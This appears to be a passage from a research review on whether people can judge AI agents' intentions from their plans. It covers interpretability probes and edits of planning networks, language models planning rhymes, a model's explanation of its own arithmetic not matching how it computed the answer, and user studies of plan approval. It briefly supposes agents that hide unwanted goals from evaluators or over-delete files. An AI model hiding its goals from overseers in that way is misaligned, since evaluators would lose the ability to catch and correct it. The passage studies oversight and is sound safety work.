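Bush and colleagues then ran a causal test on levels they designed with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for the direction that leads along the long route to the activity at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's path succeeded in 56% to 81%. With random weights of similar size, the average success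 rates were 28% to 34% for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's, although results varied widely between sets of random weights.

Changing the decoded plan therefore changed what the agent did. But the researchers had designed these levels so that both routes would work. Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar network on hard levels that require long-term planning. They made a more precise edit, using the smallest change to the network's activity that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level, and set its scores for the other directions to zero. They scored the probe's predictions with F1, a measure up to 100 that combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

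| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Edits that changed the action as intended | Same, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case, an edit counts as successful if it can produce any of the alternative moves without an obvious dead end. Edits that would push a box into a corner it can't leave tend to fail, which lowers the average.

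The probe for the next box predicts well enough for a convincing display, with a highlighted box and the caption "next", but editing the activity it reads hardly affects which box the agent pushes. The probe for box directions is only moderately better at prediction, but editing the activity it reads is many times more effective at controlling the agent. Someone who compared the two displays with the agent's later behaviour would have seen little sign of this difference in control.

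An edit can fail because it was clumsy, even if the network uses the information. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square, and found that many of them directly store future moves. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds its plan by extending these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values at obstacles delete the steps that lead into them. Editing the channels for the agent's movement directly succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The researchers attribute many of the remaining failures to moments when the agent is pushing a box, because its own movement channels have no effect then.

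They also erased parts of the network's memory. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test with a random 37 of the path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%. Together with the edits, this is strong evidence that the network uses the plan to solve the puzzle.

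### What a decoded plan would give an evaluator

A decoded plan is evidence of an agent's intentions only if changing it changes what the agent does. Accurate prediction is useful, but it isn't enough for approval. The probe for box directions can predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but a correlation measured in some situations may not hold in others. If the probe detects a by-product of planning rather than the plan itself, the two can diverge without any visible sign when the agent meets something new, which is when evaluators most need a warning. Evaluators also need to be able to correct the plan. When they strike out a step, they want the agent to drop it, but deleting an arrow from a display that only predicts has no effect on the agent.

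Even a causal plan may be unfinished when the evaluator reads it. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each episode out of their probe data because the plan was still forming. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, and while it does, its decoded plan changes 60% faster than at other times, which suggests that it is using the steps to think. In one level, it first plans to push a box down and right, then later chooses another route. A display captured before the first move could therefore show a plan that the agent will go on to change. Letting the agent compute for a few steps before anyone reads its plan would help, and six such steps also raise its success rate by 4.7%.

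The plan can also change after approval. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. This is good behaviour in a puzzle, but it would be less welcome in a storage agent whose evaluator had deliberately chosen the slower and safer way to archive.

Intent is also unusually easy to judge in Sokoban, because every level has the same goal and everyone knows it. The decoded arrows show how the agent will reach that goal. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how valuable each plan was to the network and didn't find one. So the experiments support reading an agent's next moves from its network's activity, but nobody has used this method to tell an agent with an unwanted goal from one with a good goal. Neither group asked human evaluators to judge an agent from a decoded plan, and only people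 who already understood the network have read the arrows.

### Planned words in language models

Language models write one word, or part of a word, at a time, so it is not obvious that they plan at all. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a test of this with rhyming verse. Claude 3.5 Haiku had completed a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. They found that a feature for words that rhyme with "it" and a feature for "rabbit" were already active at the beginning of the second line. They had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

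According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the rhyme feature. They also inserted a different word, such as "green", at the same point in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word, and it often rebuilt the whole line to fit that word. These results pass the causal test for one model and one kind of plan.

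Later work makes the result look less general. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui ran a similar test on three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. At the end of the first line, probes could read information about the coming rhyme in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. They then used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the output follows. Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model relied on the information at that point. In the others, a display of the "planned rhyme" would have shown information that tracked the coming rhyme but didn't influence it.

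*What's the plan?*, also from 2026, finds that steering can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, across many models. The apparent conflict with the patching results probably arises because steering shows that the model can respond to an added signal, while patching swaps one naturally occurring signal for another to test whether the model depends on it. Dependence matters more to an evaluator, because the display would show the signal that is normally there.

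*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, which counts a representation as a plan only if it helps cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models plan in this sense in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a" before that word, and removing the feature changes the output. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom plan far ahead. All of these plans concern a word or an answer a short distance away. "Archive the old ones" refers to thousands of primitive actions, and decoding a plan of that length from a language model would be much harder.

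### Plans written as text

If the storage agent runs on a language model, the simplest way to get its plan is to ask for it. People can read the answer without a decoder or any training. But the answer may have little to do with how the agent chooses its actions, because a model can learn to describe a procedure other than the one it uses.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had found the answer. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. When the researchers traced the computation, they found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and a later stage combined the two. They think the description and the computation differ because the model learns to explain from explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process. The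 example shows that a model can give a fluent, plausible description of a method it didn't use. It doesn't show that written plans go wrong in the same way, because the model was describing a calculation it had already finished.

Unlike such an explanation, a plan written in advance can affect what the agent does next. How much it does so depends on how the developer uses the text. If the program shows the plan to the evaluator and then discards it, the plan has no influence on the agent. If the program keeps the plan in the text that the model reads before each action, the plan can guide the model, but it competes with the original instructions, the contents of files and any error messages that arrive along the way. In a third arrangement, which is closer to Director, a separate program reads the approved plan and passes one step at a time to a sub-agent, which sees nothing else and still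 has to decide which files are old.

A written plan is also the easiest kind to test for control over what the agent does. A researcher can change "archive the old ones" to "list the old ones", run the agent on a copy of the server, and see whether it still deletes anything. If the edit makes no difference, the evaluator has been reading text that doesn't control the agent's actions. Researchers have begun to measure how far agents depart from their written plans, and most user studies of plan approval use written plans. For decoded activity and latent goals, by contrast, there is good evidence about what they control but none about how well evaluators read them.

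### Displays assembled from past behaviour

Someone who has recorded enough of an agent's execution can also describe its plans without access to its network or its words. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a policy graph from such recordings and derive a plan from it.

For the cooking agents, the researchers observed 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. They described each moment by a few facts, such as what the agent was holding, where its partner stood and whether the pot was empty. Then they counted how often the agent took each action in each situation, and how often each possible next situation followed. From these counts, they estimated P(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and P(s′ | a, s), the probability that situation s′ comes next.

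A person then proposes a desire, which consists of a set of situations and an action to take in them. Serving soup, for instance, means using the "interact" action while holding soup at the serving counter. An algorithm works backwards from those situations to calculate, for every other situation, the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. The evaluator sets a commitment threshold, and the agent counts as having the intention only where the probability is at least that high. Raising the threshold means that the agent will fulfil a larger share of the intentions attributed to it, but it leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

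In one of their examples, an agent is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and the threshold for attributing an intention is 50%. The graph gives a 50.5% probability that the agent will serve the soup, which is enough to attribute that intention to it. The simpler of two algorithms for explaining how the agent will do this picks the most favourable next situation at every step, and it returns a four-step plan: take the soup, move right, move down, serve. In the recorded episodes, however, the agent abandoned the attempt about half the time to let its partner serve. An evaluator who saw only the plan would think the agent was certain to serve the soup. The second algorithm samples possible futures according to their probabilities, so it can also return the failed attempts.

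A graph like this can't pass the causal test because it isn't part of the agent, so deleting a line from it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. It also covers only actions the agent took while being recorded, so a new agent has no graph. If a storage agent has only ever worked on half-empty disks, its log might contain no deletions, and the graph wouldn't show what the agent would do with its first full disk.

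Within those limits, recorded behaviour has an advantage over a written plan because it shows what the agent did. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that people readily attribute human purposes to an agent after watching it a few times, and that doing so risks self-deception and harm. An evaluator can use their numbers to check such a guess against thousands of recorded steps. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, proposes going further by extracting which of several intentions an agent prioritises. It is unknown whether these displays help people judge agents better, because Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues left human studies out of scope.

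The one way to make a policy graph control action is to run it. In their longer 2024 paper, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe surrogate agents that act on the probabilities in the graph and behave comparably to the originals. If a surrogate replaced the original, the evaluator would be approving the same policy that went on to act. However, that policy would be simplified and would have no recorded behaviour to draw on in situations the original never met.

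## How well do people infer an agent's goal from an abstract description?

People constantly infer what others want from their actions. Someone who sees a neighbour walk to a parked car, pat their pockets and turn back to the house will guess that the keys are inside. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models this ability as inverse planning, or reasoning from actions back to goals. In this model, people attribute beliefs and desires to whoever they are watching, a capacity psychologists call theory of mind. An evaluator who could do the same with three lines of text would be well equipped to judge the storage agent.

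People's skill at inferring goals may not carry over to trained agents. Inverse planning depends on knowing how the other party makes mistakes, and people have a lifetime of practice at this only with each other. The designers of a reinforcement learning agent specify its goals only indirectly, through the reward. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) points out that the resulting strategy may surprise people even when it is the best one for that reward. Training can also produce an agent that does well from one starting point and fails from another a few steps away. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) cites work on robot motion by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), who found that people learn to anticipate an agent's actions if they see enough examples, but can never fully anticipate some kinds of behaviour.

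Researchers have run experiments in which they show people excerpts from an artificial agent's past behaviour, explanations of that behaviour, or descriptions of what the agent can do. None of these is a plan written in advance, but like a plan, each includes only selected information about the agent. The experiments therefore give some idea of how well an evaluator could infer a goal from a short description.

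### Naming what drives an agent

Huber and colleagues trained three agents to play Pacman, each with a different reward. The blue-ghost agent earned the game's usual points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. The power-pill agent earned points only for eating power pills, and the fear-ghost agent earned a small reward for every step in which no ghost killed it. The researchers showed 81 people five still images of each agent's play, each shown with the move the agent chose. A program picked images of important moments, and the researchers cropped out the score. All the participants had played the game and passed a quiz on its rules.

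For each agent, participants selected up to two objects from a list of six that they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point if they selected the object that drove the agent and no other object except Pacman, which did not affect the score. The maximum possible score across the three agents was 3, and choosing at random among the permitted answers would give an average of about 0.3.

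The 30 people who saw only the images averaged 0.8. Two other groups also saw a counterfactual for each image, an altered picture of the game meant to show a situation in which the agent would have moved differently. The 28 people shown counterfactuals from an older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 shown counterfactuals from the researchers' new method averaged 1.65. The difference between the new-method group and the images-only group was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

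One of the paper's examples suggests why counterfactuals could help. Pacman doesn't take the shortest route to a pill, and an observer can't tell whether the agent is avoiding a nearby ghost or has failed to find the route. In an altered picture without the ghost, the agent heads straight for the pill. This lets the observer distinguish the agent's goals from its competence. A conditional step in a plan, such as "if a file is in use, leave it", can help evaluators make a similar distinction.

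There are reasons to be cautious about the gain. Many of the counterfactuals were wrong. When the researchers gave the agents the new method's pictures of Pacman, the agents made the intended move in only 46% to 59% of cases. The groups may also have differed in diligence. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and then excluded some, including anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, a rule that couldn't apply to the group that wasn't shown any. They excluded seven people from the new method's group and none from the group without counterfactuals.

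The scoring is also more lenient than it seems. The correct answer for the agent that survives by avoiding ghosts is "ghosts", so a participant who thought it was hunting them would have earned the same point as one who saw it was running away. Still, the highest-scoring group earned only 55% of the available points.

Participants then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, once to score as many points as possible and once to survive as long as possible. Counterfactuals made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues think the choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more. Similarly, an evaluator who correctly concludes that the storage agent's only goal is to raise the free-space reading still has to know what that would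 mean for other teams' files.

### Telling a careful agent from a hasty one

Evaluators often need to distinguish agents that have the same goal but accept different penalties in reaching it. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) describes an experiment that comes close to this. Both agents had to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five grid with trees and walls in the way. Agent A took longer routes with lower penalties, while Agent B finished as fast as it could, whatever the penalty. The difference was clearest at a wall, which A walked around and B chopped down.

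The researchers analysed answers from 121 people, who studied ten situations for each agent and then predicted its move in ten more. Each situation they studied came with counterfactuals that showed when the agent would have chopped or fired instead. People who saw counterfactuals from RACCER, the researchers' own method, predicted 76% of moves correctly, significantly more than the 71% among people who saw counterfactuals from Huber and colleagues' method.

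Participants then said which agent they would choose to keep costs down and which they would choose to finish quickly. They were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, although the same people could predict three moves in four. The RACCER group was right 53% of the time and the other group 59%, with no significant difference between them.

The two results are compatible, because people can predict a move without knowing anything that distinguishes the agents. Suppose agents A and B would make the same move in half of the situations. An observer who knew those shared moves, and guessed at random between two options in the other situations, would predict 75% of moves correctly without being able to tell the agents apart.

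People's failure to tell the two agents apart is the most troubling result in this group of studies for anyone who wants to judge intentions, because the trade-offs an agent will accept are part of its intention. The result is limited, though, because everyone in the experiment saw counterfactuals of some kind, so it doesn't show how well people would do without them. Participants also answered only two questions about preferences, after studying the agents one after the other, and some may have forgotten which was which.

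### Summaries that make people worse than chance

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal square in a small grid of four connected rooms. The agent always started in the same room during training and learned to reach the goal from there, but it usually failed from one particular other room.

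Participants watched ten clips of the agent. One group saw random clips, a second saw "critical" clips containing the moments when the agent was most certain of its next move, and a third saw counterfactual clips, in which another program steered the agent to an arbitrary place and then let it continue alone. In one test, participants saw the agent start in the unfamiliar room and picked which of three clips showed what it did next. One wrong clip showed an agent that always succeeded there, and the other showed one that failed in a visibly different way. In a separate test, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail.

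| Clips shown | Picked the right continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Counterfactual | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

Guessing would have produced the right continuation a third of the time. People who saw the counterfactual clips therefore did about as well as if they had seen no clips, and people who saw the random clips did far worse. Neither the random nor the critical clips showed the agent in the room used for the test. The most likely explanation for the 4% is that people had repeatedly watched the agent reach its goal, so they chose the clip in which it did so again. Frost and colleagues noticed, but didn't measure, that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

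These participants may have been right about the goal, but they wrongly expected the agent to pursue it competently in a new place, as a person would. An observer who assumes rational behaviour will make the same mistake whenever an agent is competent in fewer situations than its examples suggest.

The scores for predicting success are less encouraging than they seem, because each of the two agents in that test could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, always answering "fail" would have scored 75%, which is better than any of the groups did. The sample was so small that the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat of the experiment, but the gap between 4% and 33% is too large to dismiss as chance.

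The random clips were misleading even though they were a fair sample of what the agent did in familiar conditions. People who want to understand an agent commonly look at such samples. A storage agent's record of ten successful clean-ups could similarly mislead an evaluator about what it will do on its first unusual server.

### Abstract actions or keystrokes

The case for plans rests on the idea that people understand abstract actions better than primitive ones. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) tested this with a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which a hero must defeat a monster, collect a key and leave through a door. The agent's primitive actions are keystrokes. A program records the agent's behaviour and translates it into terms the user knows, such as "next to" and "alive". Each change in those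 terms becomes a candidate ability. The program then has the agent try to get from one state to another in a simulator, and infers from its successes and failures when each ability applies and what it changes. One resulting description is, in effect, that a hero next to the living monster can defeat it.

One group of 41 people read descriptions of the keystrokes, and another group of 43 read descriptions of six abilities. Both groups then saw five pairs of pictures, each showing the start and end of a stretch of play. For each pair, they chose which of five sequences would lead from the first picture to the second. The group that read about abilities answered every question significantly faster and got more answers right.

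This is good evidence that abstract actions are easier to reason with, though part of the advantage may come from the answer options, which differed between the groups. It provides little evidence about how well people infer goals, because the second picture reveals the outcome. The descriptions also cover only what the agent can do, not what it will do. Both storage agents can list files, archive them and check free space, so even a perfect list of their abilities wouldn't distinguish them.

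An abstract display also leaves out detail that people could need. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) compared complete trajectories from five Atari games with abstracted versions. A program made the abstracted versions by grouping similar moments of play and keeping one typical picture per group, reducing a long game to a short chain of pictures. Nine people with a background in computer science watched an animation of an agent and tried to find the matching trajectory among six, each from an agent trained by a different method.

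Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two displays in any game. Takagi and colleagues call the accuracy comparable and take this as a sign that the abstraction keeps the important information. But each display had only nine answers per game, so even a gap of four correct answers would not have been significant, and the experiment could have missed a large loss of accuracy. Most participants found the abstracted display useful, but one said so many frames were missing that it took a mental leap to see how the pictures represented the game.

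As with the Zelda-like game, people didn't have to name a goal in this task. They could match an animation to a trajectory by looking for similar pictures, without knowing what the agent was trying to do. The evidence that people can follow an abstract description is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can infer a goal from one.

### One display, two conclusions

People can predict an agent's actions by inverse planning, but they can also find the most similar example they were shown and assume the agent will do the same again, without considering its goal. To find out which method people use, Lage and colleagues showed 147 people a summary of an agent's behaviour, asked them to predict its action in nine new situations, and then asked how they had decided.

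In one version, the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles. Each colour carried a hidden reward or penalty, and arrows showed the agent's move on 24 of the tiles. About 27% of participants described inferring a goal, and 15% described copying the moves shown on similar tiles. The other answers were too vague to classify. The 20 people who inferred a goal predicted 66% of moves correctly, while the 11 who copied predicted 27%, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing. All participants saw the same agent but chose their own method, so some of this gap may reflect how carefully they worked.

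Participants who looked for a goal didn't always infer the same one. One thought the agent was "always working towards a blue square", while another thought it was "trying to get to the center of the screen". The researchers had told everyone that the agent navigated only by colour. If a blue square lay near the centre, these two people would predict many of the same moves, and they would discover their disagreement only when the agent was placed in a different grid.

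In the other version, the agent prescribed treatments for a disease. Participants saw six blood measurements as bars and chose among four combinations of two drugs. Here 78% described copying from similar cases, and only one person described a goal. Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy when a subject is unfamiliar. An evaluator who knows little about file servers might likewise approve the storage plan because it resembles earlier plans that turned out well. That can be a sensible way to predict an outcome, but it doesn't involve judging the agent's intentions.

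The best summary also depends on the reader's method. The researchers tested two programs on summaries of the coloured grid, one that infers rewards and one that copies. The reward-inferring program predicted all nine test moves from a summary made for it, but only 22% from one made for the copying program. The copying program predicted 78% from its own summary and 11% from the other. People showed a similar but smaller effect in the treatment task, where they were 45% accurate with the summary suited to copying and 33% accurate with the one suited to inference. In the coloured grid, where people used a mixture of methods, the choice of summary made no difference.

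A designer who wants to show an agent's goal clearly therefore has to know how evaluators will read the display. Showing three similar past plans alongside the agent's plan would suit an evaluator who copies, while giving a reason for each step would suit one who is looking for a goal.

### Predicting, naming the goal and feeling informed

Researchers often say that a display improves "understanding", a word they use for at least three measures: how well people predict an agent's next action, how well they identify its goal, and how satisfied they are with what they have seen. An improvement in one is weak evidence of improvement in the others.

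In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied agents that searched a building, cleared rubble and rescued victims. They trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no rules, to imitate an agent. The reader in this part of their work was a language model, GPT-4. They gave it the rules behind one move and asked it to explain the move and predict the next one.

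When an agent was exploring and still some way from its target, GPT-4 named its immediate goal correctly in 5 of 20 cases but predicted its next action in 19. When another agent was clearing rubble or rescuing victims and was about to reach its target, GPT-4 named the goal in all 20 cases but predicted the next action in only 8. The rules covered the current move and gave little indication of what the agent would do after achieving its goal.

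Zhang and colleagues then gave explanations to 29 people, who predicted an agent's next action before and after reading them. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with explanations based on the decision rules as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations GPT-4 based on raw examples of the agent's behaviour. If both comparisons hold, people predicted worse with the explanations based on raw examples than with none. Yet when people saw the two kinds side by side, they didn't significantly prefer the one based on the decision rules.

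In interviews, some participants said they knew that an explanation based on raw examples didn't match the agent's strategy, but liked it as much or more because it could be valid for some other agent. Participants also failed to recognise false statements in the explanations, as the statements they marked as false were not significantly more likely to be false than the rest. The interviews are more worrying for an evaluator, because these participants seem to have accepted plausibility as a substitute for accuracy.

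Explanations that satisfy people sometimes also improve their accuracy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people a simulated robot that failed to make coffee, and asked them what had gone wrong in its surroundings. The recipes included ingredients such as lava, so that people couldn't guess the answer from common sense. Some participants also saw pictures of how the world would have had to look for the robot to act correctly. Singh and colleagues report that these pictures increased people's understanding, satisfaction and trust.

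| Comparison | Prediction or diagnosis | Goal or preference | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues: new counterfactuals against none | Not measured | Better | Not higher |
| Gajcin and Dusparic: RACCER against the method above | Better | No better | Rated more useful and complete |
| Zhang and colleagues: decision rules against raw examples | Better | Not measured | No significant preference |
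| Singh and colleagues: added pictures against none | Better | Known in advance | Higher |

In the Pacman experiment, Huber and colleagues tested only whether counterfactuals made people more satisfied, but a p-value of 0.996 on this one-sided test suggests that people were less satisfied with counterfactuals than with no explanation. Yet counterfactuals did the most to help people identify what drove an agent. An evaluator's feeling of having understood a plan is therefore a poor guide to whether they have, since it can rise, fall or stay the same as accuracy improves.

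### Agents that have nothing to hide

Only a few of these results bear on intention. The Pacman experiment tested whether people could identify what an agent pursued or avoided, and the dragon experiment tested whether they could tell which drawbacks it would accept. The coloured grid provides indirect evidence, from what people wrote about the agent's aims. The others mainly test whether people can predict an agent, plan a route for it or diagnose its failures, which is more about judging competence.

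Even the more relevant experiments gave people an easier task than judging an agent that might hide its goal, since none of the agents in these eight studies did. The Pacman agents had different rewards, but each pursued its own openly, in a game whose possible objectives anyone could list. An evaluator reading the storage agent's plan has no such list, and the agent may have been rewarded for plans that evaluators like. These studies didn't test how well people detect a goal under those conditions, but people often misjudged goals that agents weren't hiding, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

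Zhang and colleagues found that a language model can miss an agent's unexpected goal even when the agent conceals nothing. In some situations in the rescue task, an agent trying to explore the whole building first would make the same move as one trying to clear rubble straight away. When the agent was exploring and GPT-4 had only raw examples of its behaviour, GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy in none of 20 cases. It assumed that the agent was there to clear rubble and rescue people, as the task description suggested. If a developer used a language model in this way to summarise an agent's plans, evaluators might read a description of the goal everyone expected instead of the agent's actual goal.

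A direct test would need pairs of agents that are equally competent but have different goals, and evaluators who don't know in advance what the unwanted goals might be. Researchers would show evaluators the agents' plans and count how often they objected to each kind. The researchers would also have to establish what each agent was pursuing, which is difficult because an agent can learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward during training. Huber and colleagues could treat the reward as the correct answer because each agent's play reflected it.

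## Can people tell a sound plan from a flawed one before it runs?

Most user studies of language-model agents test how well people judge an agent's competence, because it is easier to check whether a plan would work than to establish what the agent is trying to achieve. These studies are still closer to plan approval than the experiments with Pacman and coloured grids, because participants read an actual plan before it runs.

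### Six plans, three of them flawed

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most direct test. In it, 248 people worked online with an assistant on six everyday tasks, such as changing an alarm and paying off a credit card. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan for each task, with numbered main steps divided into more detailed substeps. It then turned each main step into one action, such as a request to a program that buys currency. The programs were simulations, so no money changed hands.

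The study used a 2×2 design with four groups of 60 to 64 people. The groups differed in whether people could edit the plan before it ran and whether they could correct the assistant's actions while it ran. For each plan, everyone answered yes or no to whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome.

He and colleagues rated every plan from 1 to 5. They counted a plan as high-quality only if it scored 5, meaning that it covered the whole request and gave all the necessary details. Three of the assistant's six plans did. A person's trust counted as "calibrated" if they trusted one of these or distrusted one of the others, and on average it was calibrated 50% of the time. That average doesn't reveal whether people were guessing or trusting everything. But in the groups that couldn't edit, everyone read the same plans, so the published scores convert directly into the share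 of people who distrusted each one. These are the figures for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene later:

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Distrusted the plan | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Both trades in one main step | 11% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | No step to look up the full card number | 21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | A last step that matches no available action | 10% | 44% |
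| Change an alarm | None | 6% | 95% |
| Book return flights | None | 13% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted 14% of the flawed plans (the hit rate) and 13% of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate). Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was therefore about 0.01, and d′ was about 0.06. Like Ana, who approved everything, these people trusted most plans. Their few objections were almost worthless as warnings, since a distrusted plan was flawed 53% of the time, compared with 50% for plans overall.

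The 64 people who could intervene during execution but couldn't edit the plans read the same six plans. They distrusted 11% of the flawed ones and 13% of the sound ones. Across both groups of participants, the rate was 12.7% for each kind of plan. With about 380 answers for each kind, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points, so the experiment was large enough to detect even a modest ability to tell them apart. That margin accounts for the choice of people but not the choice of plans. There were only three plans of each kind, and three other flaws might have produced a different result.

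He and colleagues also correlated trust with plan quality across all four groups, including the plans people had edited. The correlation was 0.056, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With nearly 1,500 answers, even a correlation this weak is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.032), but not at the stricter 0.0125 threshold they had set for their main tests.

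In the same analysis, plan quality had a much larger correlation, 0.723, with calibrated trust. He and colleagues take this to mean that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good, but the correlation could also come from people trusting plans indiscriminately. Someone who trusts every plan without reading it is right about the good ones and wrong about the bad ones, which would produce a correlation of about 0.95 on these six plans.

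### What a reader needed to know

All three flawed plans belonged to tasks that people had rated as riskier in a small pilot study, so the effects of risk and plan quality are hard to separate. This is one of several reasons to question whether people failed to judge the plans, but it can't easily explain the result. People trusted a plan less when they perceived more risk in the task (a correlation of −0.293), which should have made them distrust the flawed plans more often, as if they had spotted the flaws, but the results showed no such difference. The confound could hide real skill only if something else about the riskier tasks, such as the orderly look of a banking procedure, made people more trusting.

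A second objection is that a flawed plan can still work. Participants were asked about the outcome, and the assistant paid the credit card debt correctly in 78% of cases despite the missing step, so trusting that plan was reasonable. (He and colleagues write in their notes on the task that the assistant can't complete it without that step, which is hard to reconcile with this success rate.) The plan for the Japan trip was sound, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, so the people who distrusted the plan were right about the outcome.

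Sorting the tasks by outcome is therefore fairer. The card payment, the alarm and the flights usually succeeded, while the currency trades, the repair and the trip usually failed. People distrusted the plans in each group 13% of the time. They were no better at predicting outcomes than at recognising quality.

The currency task is the clearest case, since it never succeeded without editing and only 11% of this group distrusted the plan. The user had asked to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 US dollars. The plan's second main step, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", included substeps for both trades. Nothing was missing, and a human assistant following the plan would have made both. But the program allowed only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and stopped. To spot this flaw, a reader had to remember that rule from the tutorial and notice that the plan broke it.

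The other two flaws were similar. One plan lacked a step for looking up a customer's full card number from its last five digits, which a bank clerk would do without being told. The repair plan ended with a step to notify the user of the reservation number, which the user had asked for. This step was a flaw only because the assistant had no action for notifying anyone. In the example run that He and colleagues print, the assistant sent the repair request twice, apparently because it had to act on the extra step.

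All three flaws were therefore mismatches between a reasonable text and the program that would carry it out. He and colleagues mainly blame the plans' plausibility, since they were clear and logically structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. They also note that users couldn't tell how the assistant would turn a step into an action, and suggest showing the predicted action next to each step. A reader of the currency plan would then have seen a single purchase under a heading for two trades. They didn't test this change, but it addresses the most likely cause.

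Real evaluators rarely know how an agent's program works either, so the result counts against plan approval whatever its cause. But the cause affects how widely the result applies. People who don't read plans would miss almost any kind of problem, while careful readers who don't know the program would miss only the problems that require knowledge of it to spot.

In the alarm plan, the first main step was to set the alarm "for every day", although the user had asked for weekdays only. A substep gave the right details, Monday to Friday. Only 6% of the group distrusted this plan, and the answers don't show why the rest did not. They may have read the substep and been satisfied, or they may never have noticed the discrepancy.

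The participants also had little reason to check the plans carefully. They earned a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, but nothing for distrusting a flawed plan, and the money in the tasks wasn't theirs. However, He and colleagues had excluded anyone who failed an attention check, so those who remained were probably more careful than average. People who knew more about language models trusted the assistant more, but their trust in its plans was no better calibrated.

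Finally, much more capable models have since replaced GPT-3.5-turbo. An agent built on one of them would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind and might write better-worded plans, but neither change would make the remaining flaws easier to find. The exact percentages describe six plans from one old model, so they can't be used as estimates for current agents.

### What people did when they could edit

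Two of the four groups could add, delete, reword or split steps before the plan ran. Their edits are a second measure of judgement, which doesn't depend on how participants interpreted the question about trust. If people can tell which plans are flawed, they should repair those plans and leave the sound ones unchanged.

Of the 121 people in these groups, 104 edited at least one plan. Average plan quality fell from 3.8 to 3.6 in one group and to 3.7 in the other. These figures exclude four people whom He and colleagues removed for writing more than three low-quality plans, so the true decline was probably a little larger.

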